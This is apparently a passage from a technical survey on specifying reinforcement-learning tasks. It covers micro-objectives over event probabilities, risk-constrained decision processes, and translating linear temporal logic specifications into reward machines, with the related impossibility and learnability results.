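Two rewards are enough for that task. Let $R_1$ be 1 when the robot keeps left in corridor 1 or right in corridor 2, and 0 otherwise, and let $R_2 = -R_1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start in corridor 1, the matching policies have returns of about 5.26 and 4.74 under $R_1$, while the mismatching ones have 10 and 0. Thresholds of 2 for $R_1$ and −8 for $R_2$ require the return under $R_1$ to lie between 2 and 8, so only the matching policies are feasible. (This is Miura's own example with the labels in one corridor swapped.)

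Miura shows that this always works if all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. The occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the set of all occupancy measures, so it is never an average of other occupancy measures.

Policies that choose at random are not corners. In the corridor task, a robot that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose left or right has a return of 5 under $R_1$, so it is feasible, although it keeps to the same side in both corridors only half the time. Different rewards or additional thresholds can't exclude it, because its occupancy measure is the average of the two acceptable policies' occupancy measures. The designer can exclude it by adding the robot's previous action to the state, since the reward can then depend on how often the robot changes sides.

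## Specifying a task by events

A rule that compares several expected returns can also compare the probabilities of several events, because a probability is also an average over runs. In *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2019) propose specifying whole tasks this way. The designer lists the events that matter and says which combinations of their probabilities are better. Li and Czarnecki call each event, together with the conditions for when to start and stop watching for it, a micro-objective.

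### Two investment plans

Their opening example is an investor who chooses once between two plans:

| Plan | Gain 10 | Lose 10 | Gain 20 | Lose 20 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8 |

If the reward is the profit, both plans have an expected return of 8, and so does any policy that picks between them at random. An investor who can't afford to lose more than 15 should choose plan 1, but maximizing expected profit doesn't favor it over the other plan.

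The investor could change the reward, for instance by subtracting the square of the amount by which a loss exceeds 15. Losing 20 then counts as −45, and the average for plan 2 falls to 0.5. Li and Czarnecki accept that this works here, but they expect it to be much harder in a task such as driving, where one reward has to balance overall performance against many separate risks. She could also penalise variance, which is 36 for plan 1 and 336 for plan 2. However, two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ in how often they produce a ruinous loss.

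In the event version, the four outcomes are four events, and each plan is a list of their probabilities, $v = (v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4)$. The designer then adds an ordering of these lists. Ranking them by

$$10(v_1 - v_2) + 20(v_3 - v_4)$$

gives the same result as ranking policies by expected profit. To limit the probability of the large loss, she ranks any list with $v_4 \ge \epsilon$ below any list with $v_4 < \epsilon$. Li and Czarnecki don't say how to compare two lists on the same side of the limit, but expected profit is a natural choice. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, plan 1 now beats plan 2.

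Once the investor can choose at random, it matters whether the limit allows a loss probability of exactly $\epsilon$. If she picks plan 2 with probability $q$, she loses 20 with probability $0.3q$, so she stays within the limit as long as $q$ is below 0.5. If plan 2 gained 30 instead of 20, its average would rise to 15, and she would want $q$ to be as high as possible. But there is no highest number below 0.5, so there would be no best policy. If the limit allowed a probability of exactly $\epsilon$, she could choose $q = 0.5$, which would be best.

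### What the probability of an event tells us

If an event is recorded as an outcome $X$ that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and the mean of $X$ is $p$, then $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$. This is a Bernoulli distribution, and the mean determines all of it, including the variance, $p(1-p)$, and every quantile. Profits that average 8, by contrast, can vary widely or hardly at all. Li and Czarnecki chose yes-or-no outcomes because taking the expected value of such an outcome loses no information about its distribution.

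This is true of each event separately, but not of several events together. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light on 10% of trips and speeds on 10% of trips. These may be the same trips or entirely different ones. The two probabilities are the same in either case, so no ordering of them can express that running a red light at speed is especially dangerous. The designer can add a third event, "both on the same trip", but ten events have 1,013 combinations of two or more. The investment example avoids this difficulty because exactly one of its four events occurs in each run.

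### The parts of a micro-objective

A micro-objective has three parts:

- an initiation set $\phi$, the histories at which it becomes active;
- a termination set $\psi$, the histories at which its event has occurred;
- a time limit $T$, counted from the moment it becomes active.

The micro-objective starts and sets its timer to zero when it is inactive and the history so far belongs to $\phi$. It ends with a return of 1 if the history enters $\psi$, or with a return of 0 if the time limit passes or the run ends first. It can start again later in the same run.

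For the delivery robot from the first section, $\phi$ could contain the histories that end at the charger and $\psi$ those that end in the office, with a time limit of one step. The micro-objective then has a return of 1 if the robot goes straight from the charger to the office, and 0 if it lingers. Li and Czarnecki's histories also include the rule the agent used to choose each action, although none of their examples depends on this.

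The rest of the specification consists of the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and starting distribution, plus a set of states that end the run, a time limit, and the ordering. Because of the time limit, whether an event has occurred is always determined by the end of the run, even for an event such as "never enter $X$". For a harmful event such as a collision, the designer writes an ordering that ranks lower probabilities as better.

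The ordering may be partial, and a policy is optimal if no other policy is better. (Mathematicians would call Li and Czarnecki's orderings preorders, since they allow two different lists to tie, as the two investment plans do under expected profit.)

### A taxi and a maze

Initiation sets let a designer include intermediate goals in the objective. This connects micro-objectives to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns reusable pieces of behaviour and a higher-level policy chooses among them. Each piece, called an option, has its own starting states and stopping condition. Li and Czarnecki object that existing hierarchical methods leave these specifications out of the overall objective, so nothing indicates how well the agent should learn each option or how much that option matters compared with the main task.

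They describe a taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive her to her destination. The first micro-objective starts at the taxi's initial location and succeeds if the taxi reaches the pick-up point in time. The second starts at the pick-up point and succeeds if the taxi reaches the destination in time. The Pareto rule from the previous section ranks the policies, so a policy with success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 is neither better nor worse than one with 0.9 and 0.9.

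In the maze, the agent only has to reach the exit, and the intermediate location is a hint about the route. Li and Czarnecki add a third micro-objective, which runs from the start to the exit, and give it absolute priority. The probabilities of the two shorter stages count only when two policies are equally likely to reach the exit in time. Early in training, when no policy the agent has tried reaches the exit, all of them tie at zero and the hint can guide exploration. Once policies do reach the exit, a difference of 0.0001 in their probabilities of reaching it in time makes the hint irrelevant. Exact ties are also hard to recognise when the agent has to estimate the probabilities from experience.

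### When the best policy is random

Under a Markov reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Li and Czarnecki show with a very small example that this isn't true of event specifications. An agent makes one choice: action $a_1$ takes it to state $s_1$, and $a_2$ takes it to $s_2$. Each state has a micro-objective for reaching it in one step, and policies rank by the product of the two probabilities. If the agent chooses $a_1$ with probability $p$, its score is

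$$v_1 v_2 = p(1-p).$$

Always choosing the same action scores 0, and tossing a fair coin scores 1/4, the highest possible score. Memory doesn't help because nothing happens before the choice. As with the parcel robot's two routes, no single reward makes the coin toss the only optimal policy.

If the agent faces the same choice on two days and chooses independently each time, $p(1-p)$ is the probability that it visits $s_1$ on the first day and $s_2$ on the second. A guard who wants to cover two gates might care about this. But if the designer treats both days as one run, a guard who remembers the first day can be certain to cover both gates without randomising. Randomising would still help if the guard wanted to be unpredictable to a burglar.

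Another example, with two starting states, shows that the best policy may need memory. Li and Czarnecki combine the two examples and conclude that optimal policies for micro-objectives are in general both random and history-dependent.

### Micro-objectives that start several times or never

If a micro-objective starts several times in a run, Li and Czarnecki average its returns. In their example, the returns are 0, 0 and 1, so the value is 1/3. This averaging conflicts with the reason for using events, because a run's score can now lie between 0 and 1, and the mean score no longer determines the distribution of scores. Suppose a robot crosses a road three times a day, and each crossing counts as a success if no car has to brake. One robot makes a car brake at one crossing every day. Another makes no car brake on two days out of three, but makes one brake at every crossing on the remaining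 day. Both robots have a value of 2/3.

The definition also doesn't specify how to average over runs with different numbers of starts. If half of all runs have one start, which succeeds, and the other half have four, which all fail, then averaging within each run first gives 0.5, while pooling all the starts gives 0.2. With either method, the agent may influence how often the micro-objective starts. For example, a robot that has caused one incident at a busy crossing can improve its average by crossing an empty road nine times. The designer can avoid these problems by using a micro-objective that starts only once, at the beginning of the run, for an event such as "at least one car has to brake today".

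A run in which the micro-objective never starts has no returns to average, so the designer must choose how to count it. Suppose the best available taxi always reaches the pick-up point in time and then reaches the destination in time with probability 0.9. Another taxi stays parked all day, so its second micro-objective never starts. If such a run counts as 0, the parked taxi has the values 0 and 0 and is clearly worse. If the run counts as 1, on the grounds that no passenger the taxi collected arrived late, the values are 0 and 1. No policy can be sure of delivering on time, so none beats the parked taxi, and it counts as optimal. If runs without a start are left out, the parked taxi has no second value, and taxis that collect passengers only when the roads are quiet gain an advantage.

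### What the proof of generality establishes

Li and Czarnecki argue that their formalism is at least as general as standard reinforcement learning. They take any stationary deterministic policy $\pi^*$, define one event for each state $s$ as taking the action $\pi^*(s)$ in that state, and again rank policies by the Pareto rule. They conclude that $\pi^*$ is optimal because it always takes the chosen actions.

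This argument works only if a state that a run never visits counts as 1. Suppose an agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and $\pi^*$ presses a button at once, which ends the run. A one-way corridor leads from each room to the other, and the only action in a corridor is to keep walking. If unvisited states count as 0, $\pi^*$ scores 0.5 for each room and 0 for each corridor. An agent that first walks to the other room and presses the button there does the wrong thing in its starting room and the right thing everywhere else. It scores 0.5 for each room and each corridor, so it beats $\pi^*$. Counting unvisited states as 1 repairs the proof, but the same convention made the parked taxi optimal. A designer therefore has to choose a convention for each micro-objective.

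Even with this repair, the proof shows little about whether events are a good way to state goals. The designer must know the right action in every state before writing the specification, just as she must for the Markov reward that penalises every other action. Both constructions meet only the weakest standard from the first section. The limit on large losses and the product of two probabilities are better evidence for the formalism, because a designer could state these goals without knowing the best policy, and no single Markov reward ranks policies as they do.

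### How much the ordering has to do

In those two examples, the formalism gets its power from the ordering, which an ordinary reward can't express. The events are simple, and a reward could express the probability of any one of them. Li and Czarnecki place almost no restrictions on the ordering. They give several examples but no method for constructing an ordering.

Ranking the combinations of event probabilities may be the hardest part of the specification. The designer of a self-driving car has to decide whether a collision probability of 0.0002 with 1% of trips late is better than 0.0001 with 5% late. Ten events with only five probability levels each give almost ten million combinations. In practice she would write a formula with weights or limits, and choosing the weights involves the same balancing of conflicting aims that Li and Czarnecki consider difficult in reward design.

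They suggest that people find it hard to say what reward they receive at a given moment, but relatively easy to say how good a combination of events is. They offer this as an intuition, without experimental evidence. The claim seems more plausible for events that have happened than for probabilities of events. Most passengers could say whether they would rather arrive late or have a minor collision, but the ordering also requires them to say how much extra risk of one they would accept to lower the risk of the other.

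Some requirements already come as limits on probabilities, and a designer can copy these directly into an ordering. She can also check them by counting how often the event occurs. If the car completes 3,000 independent trips without a collision, she can be about 95% confident that the probability of a collision on a given trip is below one in a thousand. A penalty of 5,000 per collision has no comparable test, because its effect depends on the other rewards and on the environment.

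### Earlier formulations with one event

Two earlier lines of work had already based objectives on the probability of an event. In 1998, Yu, Lin and Yan proposed maximising the probability that a total cost stays within a budget $\theta_0$. As Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2014), in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, describe it, the best policy depends on the current state and on how much of the budget is left. If $P(s,\theta)$ is the highest probability of reaching a goal from state $s$ with $\theta$ left to spend, then

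$$P(s,\theta) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; P\big(s',\, \theta - C(s,a,s')\big),$$

where $C$ is the cost of a transition. $P(s,\theta)$ is 1 at a goal if the budget hasn't run out, and 0 whenever $\theta$ is negative.

In terms of micro-objectives, this task has a single event, and a higher probability is always better. Once the state includes the remaining budget, just as it included the running total for a target return, an ordinary reward expresses the task. Hou and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is then optimal. Li and Czarnecki's events are just as simple, so the need for randomness in their example comes from the ordering. Finding the best policy can still take a long time. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, show that maximising the probability of reaching a target performance is NP-hard, although an efficient algorithm exists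 when the numbers involved are small.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, combine an ordinary return with one event, entering an error state such as the explosion of a chemical plant. The agent maximises its return while keeping the probability of an error at or below a limit $\omega$. They object to including the explosion in the return as a penalty because this seems inappropriate when lives are at stake, and because the designer can't tell from a penalty how large the risk is.

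To measure the risk, they add a second signal that is 1 when the run first enters an error state and 0 otherwise. Its undiscounted sum over a run is a Bernoulli variable whose mean is the probability of an error. The central idea of micro-objectives had therefore been published fourteen years earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel's 2001 forerunner to this work, also uses an undiscounted probability of entering a fatal state.

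Geibel and Wysotzki discount the risk only as an option, to stop their algorithm from oscillating, although Li and Czarnecki describe their method as limiting discounted probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain error twenty steps away has a discounted risk of only 0.12. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk and checking the limit against the undiscounted risk.

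Their algorithm maximises $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is the expected return, $\rho$ is the risk and $\xi$ is a weight. It starts with $\xi = 0$, which gives the safest policy, and raises $\xi$ until the risk in some state exceeds the limit. They tested it on a grid of 36 cells with error states along two edges. One goal was beside the error states and another was in a safer corner. Moves went in an unintended direction with probability 0.21, and the limit on risk was 0.13. The policy with the highest return exceeded the limit in two cells, but the algorithm found a policy that met it in every cell outside the error states.

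If return and risk have the same discount factor, the weighted sum is equivalent to a penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state. The algorithm is then a search for a suitable penalty, so it can miss the best policy, just as a fixed penalty on collisions can. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the best policies are generally random and change over time, but they restrict the search to stationary deterministic ones for efficiency and predictability.

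| Formulation | Events | What counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Lin and Yan | The total cost stays within a budget | A higher probability |
| Geibel and Wysotzki | The run enters an error state | A higher return, with the probability at or below a limit |
| Li and Czarnecki | Any list of events | Any ordering of their probabilities |

Li and Czarnecki regard both earlier formulations as too specialised to replace expected return. Their formulation allows any number of events, with any ordering, and gives each event its own start and time limit. They also show how to rewrite ordinary rewards in terms of events, which a later section examines.

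### Learning from an event specification

The earlier formulations came with algorithms, but Li and Czarnecki leave algorithms to future work, along with compact ways of representing many similar micro-objectives. The product example shows why standard methods aren't enough. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the best one. Here the actions lead to the probabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have a product of 0, so an agent that compares actions one at a time can't discover that mixing them is better.

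Some orderings are easier to learn from. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained a simulated car to change lanes and yield at intersections. They used a version of thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which ranks objectives by priority and treats an objective as satisfied once its value passes a threshold. The method suits a designer who puts making collisions rare ahead of every other objective, but it doesn't cover arbitrary orderings such as the product.

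No later work seems to develop an algorithm for micro-objectives, test them on a realistic task, or respond directly to the proposal. So it is still unknown whether designers would find an ordering of probabilities easier to write than a reward.

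## Events in temporal logic and their conversion into rewards

Li and Czarnecki allow any set of histories as an event, but they provide no language for describing such sets. Temporal logic is one such language, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for statements about how a program behaves over time. Engineers use it to check software for errors, and many researchers now use its linear form, linear temporal logic (LTL), to specify tasks for reinforcement learning agents. Each formula defines an event, and a policy's score is the probability of that event. Training an agent with standard algorithms requires converting the formula into rewards. This conversion is exact for some combinations of formula and reward, and provably fails for others.

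### Four specifications

LTL formulas are built from simple statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is in room A". Besides "not", "and" and "or", the language has four operators for time:

- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds from the next step;
- $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ (until): $\varphi$ holds at some step, and $\psi$ holds at every step before it;
- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step;
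- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.

The last two are abbreviations, since $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ means "true $\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$" and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ means "not $\mathsf{F}$ not $\varphi$". Four short formulas cover much of what designers ask for:

| Specification | Formula | Can a finite history confirm it? | Can a finite history refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
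| Reach A | $\mathsf{F}A$ | Yes | No |
| Never enter B | $\mathsf{G}\neg B$ | No | Yes |
| A, then B | $\mathsf{F}(A \wedge \mathsf{XF}B)$ | Yes | No |
| Visit A again and again | $\mathsf{GF}A$ | No | No |

The formula for "A, then B" allows the robot to pass through B before it visits A. To forbid that, the designer can add $\neg B\,\mathsf{U}\,A$.

No finite history can show whether the last formula is true, because a robot may stop visiting A after a thousand visits, or begin visiting it infinitely often after a thousand steps away. With a deadline, a finite history is enough. For example, $A \vee \mathsf{X}A \vee \mathsf{XX}A$ means "reach A within two steps", and after two steps we know whether it is true. LTL normally describes runs that never end, but Li and Czarnecki's time limits mean that a finite history is also enough for all their events.

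LTL cannot express "A holds at every second step, whatever happens in between". This property is omega-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can check it on infinite runs. Omega-regular specifications strictly generalise LTL, as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes. An LTL formula also describes only one run at a time, so requirements about what an agent could have done need a branching-time logic, which a later section covers.

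### From a formula to a reward

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and then open a door. The formula is $\mathsf{F}(\text{key} \wedge \mathsf{XF}\,\text{door})$. To turn it into an automaton, ask after each step what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. At the start, that is the whole formula. Any step without the key leaves it unchanged. Once the robot has the key, all that remains is $\mathsf{F}\,\text{door}$, and once it then opens the door, nothing remains. There are only three possible remainders, and they become the states of the automaton:

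| State | What remains | After "key" | After "door" | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | $\mathsf{F}(\text{key} \wedge \mathsf{XF}\,\text{door})$ | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{door}$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$ | Nothing | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |

The next step is to join this memory to the robot's own state. Suppose the robot starts in a hall with the key room on the left and the door room on the right, and from either room it can only return to the hall. Its new state is a pair $(s,q)$, such as "in the hall, with the key". If $L(s')$ is the set of statements that are true in $s'$ and $\delta$ is the table above, the joined transition probabilities are

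$$P\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The designer doesn't need to know $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for this. The agent acts in the real environment and updates $q$ from the table as it goes.

Finally, the designer gives a reward of 1 for the move from $q_1$ to $q_2$ and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the expected total reward equals the probability of success. For "never enter B", the designer gives a reward of −1 on first entering B and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward is minus the probability of entering B.

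With the joined state, a stationary policy can turn left in the hall when it lacks the key and right when it has it, which opens the door in three moves. A deterministic policy that depends only on the room never finishes, because it always turns the same way in the hall. If the policy instead turns left or right there with equal probability, it finishes in seven moves on average.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, found in most papers on the subject, that it calls the natural approach. The method translates a temporal logic formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, attaches rewards, and runs a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. This can take a lot of computation because, in the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the number of basic statements.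 Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) try to avoid this problem in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* by not constructing an automaton.

### Why discounting can reverse the ranking

Standard algorithms discount rewards, so the expected return is no longer the probability of success. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. A short, risky route reaches the goal after one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. A long, safe route always reaches it.

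| Discount factor | Risky route, 1 step | Safe route, 20 steps | Safe route, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.818 | 0.134 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.980 | 0.819 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.980 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent prefers the risky route to the 20-step safe one, although the safe route is more likely to succeed. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 makes the agent prefer the 20-step safe route, but it still prefers the risky route when the safe one takes 107 steps or more. In general, the agent prefers the safe route only if $\gamma^{n-1} > 0.9$, where $n$ is the length of the safe route, and no $\gamma$ below 1 satisfies this for every $n$.

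The designer could measure the longest route and choose $\gamma$ accordingly, but the length may itself depend on chance. Suppose that on the safe route the agent repeats an attempt that succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ until it works. The discounted value of this route is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, this is about 0.5, even though the agent is certain to arrive eventually. To choose a large enough discount factor, the designer has to know how small $\varepsilon$ can be, but in reinforcement learning the transition probabilities are usually unknown.

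Discounting also shrinks the penalty for distant accidents, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's discounted risk. If entering B carries a penalty of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent prefers a certain accident after 500 steps, with a discounted penalty of 0.0066, to a 1% chance of one on the first step, with an expected discounted penalty of 0.0099.

Without discounting, the ranking is right, but an agent that plans one step at a time may wait forever, as it could when maximising the probability of exceeding a target return.

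### Reward machines and what they can express

The automaton with its reward is an example of a reward machine, which Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, a rule $\delta_u$ for updating the memory after each transition, and a rule $\delta_r$ that gives a reward function for each memory state. The discounted return is

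$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \delta_r(u_t)(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

With one memory state, the machine gives an ordinary Markov reward. Additional states let it record the last action, which the "exclusive or" task requires.

Reward machines can also give partial credit, such as 0.1 for picking up the key. This helps an agent learn, but it may change which policy is best. Suppose opening the door earns 1. A robot that always fetches the key and then stops has a total reward of 0.1. A robot that fetches the key with probability 0.08 and then always opens the door averages 0.088, which is less than the robot that never opens the door.

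A reward machine and an LTL formula can both refer to the past, yet neither can express everything the other can. Subramani and colleagues prove this, and they compare both with limit-average rewards, where the score of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. Their comparison concerns orderings of stationary policies, and three small cases are enough to see the differences:

| Required ordering | LTL | Discounted rewards | Average rewards |
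|---|---|---|---|
| Three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, all at different ranks | No | Yes | Yes |
| All policies that eventually leave a room tie, and rank above the one that never leaves | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policies that differ only in their first action rank by that action | Yes | Yes | No |

In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single history, which either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't. Each such policy therefore scores either 0 or 1, so LTL cannot rank three of them in strict order (Proposition 3.6).

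LTL can express the ordering about leaving the room, but discounted rewards cannot (Proposition 3.5). A stationary policy that leaves with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step satisfies "eventually leave" with probability 1 if $\varepsilon$ is positive and probability 0 if $\varepsilon = 0$. A discounted return changes continuously with the policy, with or without a reward machine, so if it is the same for all positive $\varepsilon$, it must also be the same for $\varepsilon = 0$. An average reward can jump at $\varepsilon = 0$, because a reward of 1 for every step outside the room averages 1 if the agent ever leaves.

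Average rewards have the opposite weakness (Proposition 3.7). Without memory, they give two policies that behave identically after the first step the same long-run average, even if their first actions differ. A reward machine could record the first action and give a reward of 1 at every later step if that action was the right one. The translation to average rewards discussed below depends on this kind of memory.

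The failure in Proposition 3.5 is harmless if the designer only needs the optimal policy to be correct. A discounted reward for leaving the room ranks leaving immediately above leaving later, although both are equally good under LTL. The optimal policy under this reward still satisfies the formula. In the example of the risky and safe routes, however, the discounted reward makes the wrong policy optimal.

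### Tasks that never end

The task "visit A again and again" is written $\mathsf{GF}A$, and the formula left to satisfy is still $\mathsf{GF}A$ whether or not the robot has just visited A. No transition completes the task, so there is no obvious moment to give the reward. Büchi automata, which are automata for infinite runs, mark some transitions as accepting, and a run succeeds if it makes accepting transitions infinitely often. For this task, the accepting transitions are the visits to A.

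Giving a reward of 1 for every accepting transition can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the specification. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two policies. The first makes an accepting transition every ten steps, forever, so it satisfies the specification with probability 1. With probability 0.5, the second makes one at every step, forever, and otherwise it never makes any, so it satisfies the specification with probability 0.5. If rewards start at step 0 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected returns are about 10.5 for the first policy and 50 for the second. Long-run average reward also favors the second policy, with expected values of 0.1 and 0.5.

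Hahn and colleagues solve this by making the number of visits irrelevant once it is infinite. They add a target state to the joined environment. After each accepting transition, the run moves to the target with a small probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues as before. The agent's only aim is to reach the target. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are, so the two policies now score 1 and 0.5.

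A run with finitely many accepting transitions can also reach the target by chance. An agent that visits A 100 times and then falls into a trap reaches the target with probability $1-\zeta^{100}$. For $\zeta = 0.99$ this is 0.63, so the agent wrongly scores higher than a policy that succeeds with probability 0.5. For $\zeta = 0.9999$ it is 0.01. In any finite environment the scores approach the true probabilities as $\zeta$ approaches 1, but how close $\zeta$ has to be depends on the environment.

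A value of $\zeta$ close to 1 also makes rewards arrive very late. With $\zeta = 0.999$ and a visit every ten steps, the agent needs 10,000 steps on average to reach the target. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, therefore replace the target with more frequent rewards. If a run makes $N$ accepting transitions, its chance of reaching the target is

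$$1-\zeta^N = (1-\zeta)\,(1+\zeta+\dots+\zeta^{N-1}).$$

The designer can give a reward of $1-\zeta$ at each accepting transition, multiply later rewards by $\zeta$ at those transitions, and apply no discount elsewhere, so time between accepting transitions does not reduce the return. The expected return is unchanged, but the agent receives some reward the first time it takes an accepting transition. The discount varies between transitions, as in Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

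Some formulas need a more complicated automaton. For example, $\mathsf{FG}\,\text{goal} \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg\text{trap}$ requires the agent to eventually stay in a goal region forever and never enter a trap. No deterministic Büchi automaton can check the first half, because no finite part of a run is enough to establish that the agent has entered the goal region for the last time. Earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues used Rabin automata, which have pairs of good and bad transitions. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it makes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. They defined a separate reward function for each pair, positive for good transitions and negative for bad ones. Hahn and colleagues show that this method can miss the optimal policy and underestimate the probability of success. For instance, if chance decides which of two pairs a run can satisfy,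 each reward function covers only some of the successes.

Hahn and colleagues instead use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which leave one guess to the agent. The agent chooses when to declare that it will stay in the goal region from then on. After that, every step in the region is an accepting transition, and leaving the region moves the automaton to a part with no accepting transitions. This guess is an extra action in the joined environment, so an ordinary algorithm can learn when to take it. Automata with arbitrary guesses would not work, because guessing correctly might require knowledge of the future.

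### What an agent can learn without knowing the probabilities

Both $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ have to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. Alur and colleagues ask whether another translation could avoid this dependence. They call a translation optimality-preserving if it uses only the states, actions, labels and formula, and if every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the original formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. They prove that no such translation turns all LTL formulas into discounted reward machines while leaving the environment unchanged.

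A simple example shows why. An agent can *jump*, which takes it to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise into a pit, or *climb*, which takes it to the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves it where it was. If $\varepsilon = 0$, climbing never reaches the goal, so the agent should jump. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, an agent that keeps climbing reaches the goal with probability 1, so it should never jump. A reward machine that works in both cases must give some policy that jumps a strictly higher score than always climbing when $\varepsilon = 0$. But discounted returns change gradually with the transition probabilities, so that policy still scores higher when $\varepsilon$ is positive but tiny, even though always climbing is then better. The argument applies to any rewards and any fixed discount factor, even for a formula as simple as "reach the goal".

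Alur and colleagues also consider translations that change the environment in ways an agent can simulate without knowing the probabilities, such as adding memory or Hahn and colleagues' target state. They require these translations to be robust, meaning that a nearly optimal policy for the translated task must also be nearly optimal for the original. No robust translation to discounted rewards exists for "reach A" or "never enter B".

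One could also look for an algorithm that learns directly from the formula instead of translating it into rewards. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a PAC-MDP guarantee (for "probably approximately correct"). This means that, with the required confidence, the error of the algorithm's current policy exceeds the permitted error at most $N$ times during training. The number $N$ is fixed in advance and depends on the numbers of states and actions, the size of the specification, the permitted error and the required confidence, but must not depend on the transition probabilities.

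Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has this guarantee for "never enter B" or "reach A". Suppose an agent can stay where it is, with probability $\delta$ of falling into B at each step, or move away, which leads into B with probability 0.5 and otherwise to permanent safety. Staying is safe forever if $\delta = 0$, but if $\delta$ is one in a million, staying eventually leads to B with probability 1, so the agent should move. Yet in both cases, an agent that stays for 10,000 steps has at least a 99% chance of seeing no accident. Any number of steps fixed in advance is too small for some $\delta$. A discounted reward avoids the problem because an accident a million steps away hardly changes the return, so staying has almost the same value in both cases.

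In concurrent work, Yang, Littman and Carbin extended this result to every LTL formula that is not finitary. A formula is finitary if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds, as with "reach A within two steps". All four specifications at the start of this section are non-finitary, so none of them is learnable in this sense. If a task has a deadline, a record of the past makes it possible to express the task as an ordinary reward on runs of fixed length, which an agent can learn. A designer who needs a guarantee on the amount of training can therefore replace "never enter B" with "don't enter B in the next 10,000 steps", if she accepts that the agent may enter B after that.

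Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee. It requires the learned policy's probability of success to approach the best possible value as training continues, with no bound on how long this takes. In 2021, Alur and colleagues did not know whether any algorithm could guarantee this for all LTL formulas. Le and colleagues settled the question in 2024. They proved that a reward machine can express any omega-regular task in a finite environment so that the policies that maximize average reward are also optimal for the task. Constructing the machine does not require knowing the transition probabilities. An agent can find these policies in the limit by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems.

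Average rewards help because delays don't affect them. For "reach A", the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot has arrived. The average reward is then the probability of arriving, whether it takes 20 steps or a million. Tasks such as "visit A again and again" need more care, since rewarding each visit favours frequent visits over reliable ones. The machine has to reward every successful way of continuing at the same rate, and which ways exist depends on which transitions are possible. These transitions aren't known in advance, so the machine needs memory to record the ones that have occurred so far.

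Le and colleagues' result is consistent with the impossibility proofs, which rule out a fixed discount factor and a preset limit on mistakes. If the discount factor keeps rising during training, it eventually becomes high enough for any particular $\varepsilon$ in the choice between jumping and climbing. But the agent can't tell when that has happened, so it can never guarantee that its current policy is nearly optimal.

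### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Practical methods have to cope with these limits and with rare rewards. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, criticises earlier algorithms with optimality guarantees for needing very large amounts of data and not making clear how to choose the parameters the guarantee depends on. Shao's algorithm combines Q-learning on the joined state with "counterfactual imagining", and it needed less data than existing methods in tests on small environments such as a frozen lake and an office.

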